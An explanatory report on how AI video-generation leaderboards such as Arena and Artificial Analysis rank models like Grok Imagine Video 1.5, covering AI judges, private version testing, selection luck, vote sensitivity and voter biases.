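Gemini 4 Argon came fourth in the human votes because nobody voted on the 55 videos it failed to deliver. Counting those as zero drops it to seventh. Of the 224 missing videos, 169 were final renders that started too late, ran too slowly or never started. Videos blocked by a content filter would affect the rankings in the same way.

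### Research tests of Grok models

None of the research benchmarks in this section gives a score for version 1.5. *V2V-Bench* (2026) comes closest, comparing a Grok model with Google's Veo 3.1 and the open model Open-Sora 2 at editing existing videos. The paper came out in June, when version 1.5 could only start from an image, so the Grok model was almost certainly the earlier one.

Grok came out ahead in both automatic scores and human votes for preserving the source video's structure, layout and content. The results differed more on general quality. People often preferred the look, smooth motion and image quality of Veo's clips, while Grok led on several automatic measures of appearance. The automatic scores were therefore more reliable for fidelity, which the software can check against the source video, than for general quality.

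xAI ran a test of its own on Grok Imagine 1.0 with IVEBench, another benchmark for video editing. Human raters preferred the Grok clip to Runway Aleph's 64.1% of the time and to Kling O1's 57% of the time, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. On the Elo scale those results correspond to leads of about 100 and 49 points. A developer's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but the results are in line with the earlier model's strong record in public votes on video editing.

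### How closely automatic scores follow human votes

For each prompt, Inbasekar and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write ten questions about each quality, such as smooth motion or lighting, and then grade the clips on each question from 1 to 5. The model with the higher average on a prompt won that matchup, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the wins into scores. Gemini's scores ranked the six text-to-video models in the same order as the 2,696 human votes did. A random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching all six places.

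That is a good result on a fairly easy test. Veo 3.1 Fast scored 259 points above the weakest model in the human votes, a gap at which voters would prefer its clips to that model's about 82% of the time. The votes didn't clearly separate the models in third to fifth place, so the judge's agreement with the human order there is partly luck. The paper claims only that the judge found the same three tiers. On Arena's December board, version 1.5 was within four points of the models on either side, and the study gives no reason to think an AI judge could order models that close.

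Diao and colleagues also found that their judges were better at ranking systems than at comparing individual pairs of videos. The judges' ranking of the nine agents differed from the human one only in the last two places, a rank correlation of 0.98, but they agreed with people on just 73% of pairs. Errors on single pairs can average out over 239 tasks, as long as they don't consistently favour one system. Inbasekar and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other even less often, though on different videos, so the 73% is less bad than it looks.

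Human votes can also correct an AI judge, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *K-Sort Eval*, demonstrate. They start with sets of four clips that a person has already ranked, add a clip from the new model, and ask the judge to rank all five. The judge's order for the four old clips shows how far to trust it on that set. The estimate of the new model's strength θ then becomes a mixture:

$$\tilde{P}(\theta \mid D) = \lambda' \, P(\theta \mid D) + (1 - \lambda') \, P(\theta)$$

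Here D is the judge's ranking, P(θ) is the estimate before that ranking, and P(θ | D) is what the estimate would be if the judge were fully reliable. The weight λ′ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the judge agrees with the person about the old clips, so the ranking then changes the estimate more.

With this correction, the results were consistent with the human-voted arena and usually required fewer than 90 runs of the new model. However, Li and colleagues had first removed human rankings that differed too much from the arena's overall order. This filter excludes careless votes but also those of people with unusual taste, and it probably makes the arena's ranking easier to reproduce.

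### What a score can diagnose

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 systems that generate video and sound from text, using 500 detailed prompts. Separate programs measure the picture, the sound and the match between them. The results for four of the models show why separate scores are useful. Higher is better in every column except the timing error, which measures how far apart in time a sound and its visible event are.

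| Model | Technical picture quality | Match between sound and prompt | Timing error | Lip sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 13.39 | 0.234 | 0.678 | 1.509 |
| Sora 2 | 7.57 | 0.248 | 0.810 | 1.331 |
| Kling 2.6 | 11.41 | 0.250 | 0.785 | 1.502 |
| Wan 2.6 | 11.87 | 0.257 | 0.882 | 1.081 |

Of these four, Wan 2.6 had the sound that best fitted the prompt, but the worst timing and lip movement. Employees of Kuaishou, which makes Kling, co-wrote the paper, though Kling 2.6 doesn't lead on most of these measures.

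The picture score is a poor guide to what people like. Sora 2 scored little more than half as high as Veo 3.1, yet Arena's voters put Sora 2 Pro only two points behind Veo 3.1 in text-to-video, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. This may be partly because Sora 2 Pro, the more expensive version, looks better, but the scoring program may also be penalising noise or blur that viewers hardly notice.

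Cao and colleagues check for faults of motion and physics with an AI judge that must explain its reasoning before giving a score. It separately grades jerky movement, distorted bodies, objects that vanish when something passes in front of them, and sounds that don't suit the material on screen. The paper identifies realistic audio as a bottleneck for current models.

How a judge samples a clip limits which faults it can find. To check physics, Inbasekar and colleagues give their judge about 12 frames from roughly the first two seconds, because they say such faults are most apparent when an action starts. The judge would miss a glass that falls through a table in the fifth second. It also receives only still frames, so it can't assess sound. Diao and colleagues avoid that limitation by having one of their three panels send questions about sound to a model that can process audio.

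Measurements like these could show whether version 1.5's weakness with sound comes from timing, lip movement or the voices, and whether its motion and physics improved over the earlier model, as xAI claims. T2AV-Compass uses text prompts, so no one could have tested version 1.5 on it before xAI added text-to-video in August.

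## Studies of how voted leaderboards can mislead

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 led Seedance 2.0 by 6 points when it took first place on Arena. A developer could gain about that much by luck alone if it privately tested five identical versions of a model and released the one with the best score. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but other developers have tested many versions of their models on Arena before a release. Nearly all the research on this problem is about text models, so applying it to video is largely inference.

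### Private testing and unequal exposure

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, the text leaderboard that Arena started with. They gathered records of about two million battles and tracked 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that submits models to the leaderboard. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

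"The Leaderboard Illusion" used about 5,800 battles collected from Arena in early 2025 to identify who was testing unreleased models. It found that Meta tested 27 versions on the text leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of versions they never released, so a company could withhold its worse results.

The researchers also submitted one model that answers questions about images twice, without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. One entry scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four rival models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about ±21, so chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would rarely produce that gap, so one version was probably better.

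Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with up to 22% for an xAI model and up to 3.3% for one from the small developer Reka.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts. To test whether such data helps, they trained copies of a small language model on different data mixtures and had an AI judge compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena users. The judge preferred the copy trained without Arena data 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data 49.9% of the time. The second copy did slightly worse on a general-knowledge test, so the gain seems specific to Arena.

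xAI is among the companies whose video models appear in the most battles. Its earlier model took part in more than a third of image-to-video battles between March and the autumn. xAI has probably received hundreds of thousands of images and prompts from the voters who decide the ranking, though there is no evidence that it trained on them. Artificial Analysis also has to send its prompts to the developers' servers. Its prompt set is small and fixed in advance, which would make it easier to prepare for, but Artificial Analysis regularly replaces prompts.

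Retired models can also distort a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 text models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models, removing one halfway through altered the final order when the mix of prompts was also changing. The old votes still counted, but they came from a different kind of prompt. Arena's video board may have the same problem, because it keeps old votes for models like Pika 2.2. Artificial Analysis avoids most of this problem on its text-to-video boards by counting only votes between models it still lists.

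### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It denied that private testing was secret or reserved for large companies. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy didn't.

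Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs like xAI and OpenAI. That would mean roughly three to five models for xAI, which may not all have been versions of the same model.

Arena has the better argument about how much a developer gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates that testing 50 versions gains a developer about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. It also defended choosing among versions that really differ, saying this helps developers find and release their best model.

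The two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, so Arena dismissed the difference as ordinary noise. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

The argument over data is partly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the study put it at 8.8%. The lower figure leaves out open-weight models that aren't fully open source. With those included, Singh and colleagues' numbers add up to 38.6%. Arena also objected that the study's training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so it didn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. Arena acknowledged showing the best models more often, which it said improves the site for users.

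Arena has since changed some of its rules:

- It promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.
- The same document promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, promises only "portions" of the data.
- In its reply, Arena planned to label scores "provisional" if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September is stricter and covers any model that it tested anonymously before release.

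Arena didn't adopt the two main recommendations, to publish every private score and to cap the number of private versions. It still lets developers test several versions and withdraw them before release.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". A company that wants an unreleased model listed must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

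### How much luck can add

Suppose a score has a 95% margin of ±11 points, so its standard error σ is about 5.6 points. If a developer tests n identical versions and publishes the highest score, that score will be too high on average by

$$\text{expected excess} = c_n \times \sigma$$

where c_n is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five versions it is 1.163, so the excess is about 6.5 points. The margin of ±11 is the one Seedance 2.0 had on Arena in April. Version 1.5's debut margin was probably nearer ±9.

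| Identical versions tested | Expected excess at ±11 | Expected excess at ±9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 27 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 12.6 | 10.3 |

These figures are close to Arena's own estimate of 11 points for 50 versions. They also show how easily luck can decide first place. If xAI had tested five versions that were as good as Seedance 2.0, and all six scores were equally noisy, its top-scoring version would have had a five-in-six chance of finishing ahead.

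No public source shows how many versions of the model xAI tested. Arena probably collected some of version 1.5's votes before the preview came out, but that could happen even if xAI tested only one version. Testing before release is also common; LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests alongside more than 400 public models. A screenshot in ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* report shows that Seedance 2.0's April score carried the "preliminary" label too, so Arena had probably also tested that model anonymously.

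By the autumn, when version 1.5 had 137,459 votes, an excess of 5.3 points from selection on the first 5,500 votes would have shrunk to about 0.2 points. This kind of luck could explain some of the model's 17-point fall after its debut, but not most of it. xAI would have had to test several thousand identical versions to expect an excess of 17 points.

Choosing the best of several versions raises the score less when chance affects all the versions in similar ways. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied language models that answer the same test questions. Closely related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so in the paper's examples choosing among 27 of them was like choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, different people judge each version on different requests, so chance probably affects each version's score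 more independently. Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set of prompts, so chance would affect related versions more similarly there. Its rules allow models that will be public later, but they don't mention testing several versions of one model.

A winner's score is likely to be a little too high even without private testing, because the top-ranked model was probably somewhat lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 scored tests of language models by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks and re-ranking the models. The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On a programming test with 173 models, the researchers couldn't clearly separate the top 13.

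The same effect should occur with both public voters and selected evaluators, because it only requires close competition. In October, the top seven models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for video with sound were so close that H3's winning score was probably slightly inflated.

### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. None of the leaderboards they studied ranks video models.

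| Data | Judges | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (text) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

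The two Chatbot Arena votes were surprising losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved that version ahead of another version of GPT-4 that had been just above it. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the votes for their effect, and removing two random votes would almost never matter. Basketball rankings are nearly as sensitive to removing a few results, so the number of votes needed to change the order mainly reflects how close the top two competitors are.

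Version 1.5's debut lead was fragile in the same way. If about half of its 5,500 votes were wins, removing k of those wins lowers its win rate by about k/11,000. A 6-point lead corresponds to 0.86 percentage points of win rate, so removing about 95 wins would erase it. That is about 0.01% of the roughly one million votes the board had by then.

Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's more robust result to its expert judges and carefully written questions, which would favour Artificial Analysis's approach. But MT-bench ranked only six models, so it probably had fewer near-ties, which screening the evaluators doesn't resolve.

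Careless votes are more of a problem for open sites, which can only filter them out afterwards. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena's votes with random ones moved models by up to five places. Random votes bring scores closer together, so the same change would shrink a 52-point lead to about 47 points.

### Organised voting

People could also try to push a favourite model up the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 paper written with help from Chatbot Arena's developers, found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) put the number in the hundreds. Both studies used offline copies of the text leaderboard, so they didn't affect the real one.

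Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. After the first study, it began adding logins and a test to check that voters are human. The daily limit on video generations also makes vote rigging harder. Under the March limit, casting a thousand votes in one day would have taken at least 500 accounts, and many of those votes wouldn't have involved the model being promoted. There is no public evidence of organised voting on the video boards.

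Outsiders can't vote on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, so this kind of campaign wouldn't work there. A dishonest evaluator could still skew the results somewhat, probably more than one dishonest visitor to Arena could, because Artificial Analysis presumably has fewer evaluators than Arena has voters.

### Whether voters can recognise a model

Hiding the models' names helps only if voters can't tell which model made a clip, and software can often identify it. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) and *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) both report that image models have a recognisable style, even when the person trying to identify them doesn't choose the prompt.

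The evidence on video is more mixed. *SAGA* (2025) identifies the exact model behind a video after training on few labelled examples. But the method in *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026), which needs no training, was right on its first guess only 20.5% of the time.

None of these studies tested human voters. A regular user could probably rule out some models, since a silent clip is unlikely to come from version 1.5. That could influence votes on a public site, where some voters may have strong feelings about Musk. Paid evaluators could also recognise a model's style, but they have less reason to vote on that basis.

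### What sways viewers

Sound can raise a model's score a lot, as Veo 3's two scores on Arena suggest. When both clips have sound, how they look may matter more. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people rated two systems that generate video with audio, scoring nine qualities across 300 prompts. *Omni-Judge* concludes that "visual precision defines preference", and the systems did differ most in visual appeal. But the raters scored each quality separately, so the ratings don't show which one would decide a vote.

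To measure a single quality, researchers have to tell raters to ignore the others. When raters judge whether sound matches the picture, *SyncReward* (2026) tells them to ignore resolution, colour, smoothness of motion and loudness. A leaderboard vote is one overall verdict, so any of these can affect it, except on Artificial Analysis, which evens out loudness.

The wording of the prompt can matter nearly as much as a new version of the model. In *MOVA*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, which makes video with sound, in a small voting arena. Its score rose from 982.9 to 1,025.3 when another AI model rewrote the prompts to add detail. At that difference, voters would prefer the clips from rewritten prompts about 56% of the time. The 42-point gain is close to the 52-point gap between version 1.5 and its predecessor on Arena.

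Artificial Analysis turns on prompt rewriting if the developer recommends it, so its scores can depend on the rewriter as well as the video model. The same could happen on Arena if a developer rewrites prompts on its own servers.

Yu and colleagues also found that a setting that improved the match between sound and picture lowered the model's score with voters by about 11 points. They suspect the setting made the model follow the prompt less closely.

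A single vote also doesn't show whether a clip won because it looked good or because it did what the user asked. For *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), annotators judged the two separately because models can rank very differently on them. In their survey of image and video generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations often overstate progress by rewarding appearance over structure, consistency and cause and effect. This could plausibly affect both kinds of voting, because a clip of five to ten seconds leaves little time for inconsistencies to appear.

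In May 2026, Arena reported that voters favoured the model on the left side of the screen in battles that began as ordinary chats. It corrected the scores on four leaderboards, none of them for video. Artificial Analysis assigns the sides at random, so this bias favours neither model on average.

### The case for voted leaderboards

Voting has strengths. Hiding the models' names stops most people from choosing a brand they like, even if a few can guess the model. Collecting many votes reduces the effect of luck and of any one person's taste, but it can't remove a preference that most voters share.

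New prompts make it hard for developers to prepare a model for a leaderboard. On the text leaderboard, repeated prompts weakened this protection. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Image-to-video requests probably repeat less often, since many people upload their own pictures.

The best argument for trusting voted leaderboards is that separate groups of voters often agree. H3, Seedance 2.5, Wan 3.0, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and Seedance 2.0 all ranked above version 1.5 on Artificial Analysis in October and on Arena in December. A developer that tested several private versions on Arena and got lucky with one couldn't count on the same luck at Artificial Analysis, where different people judge different clips.
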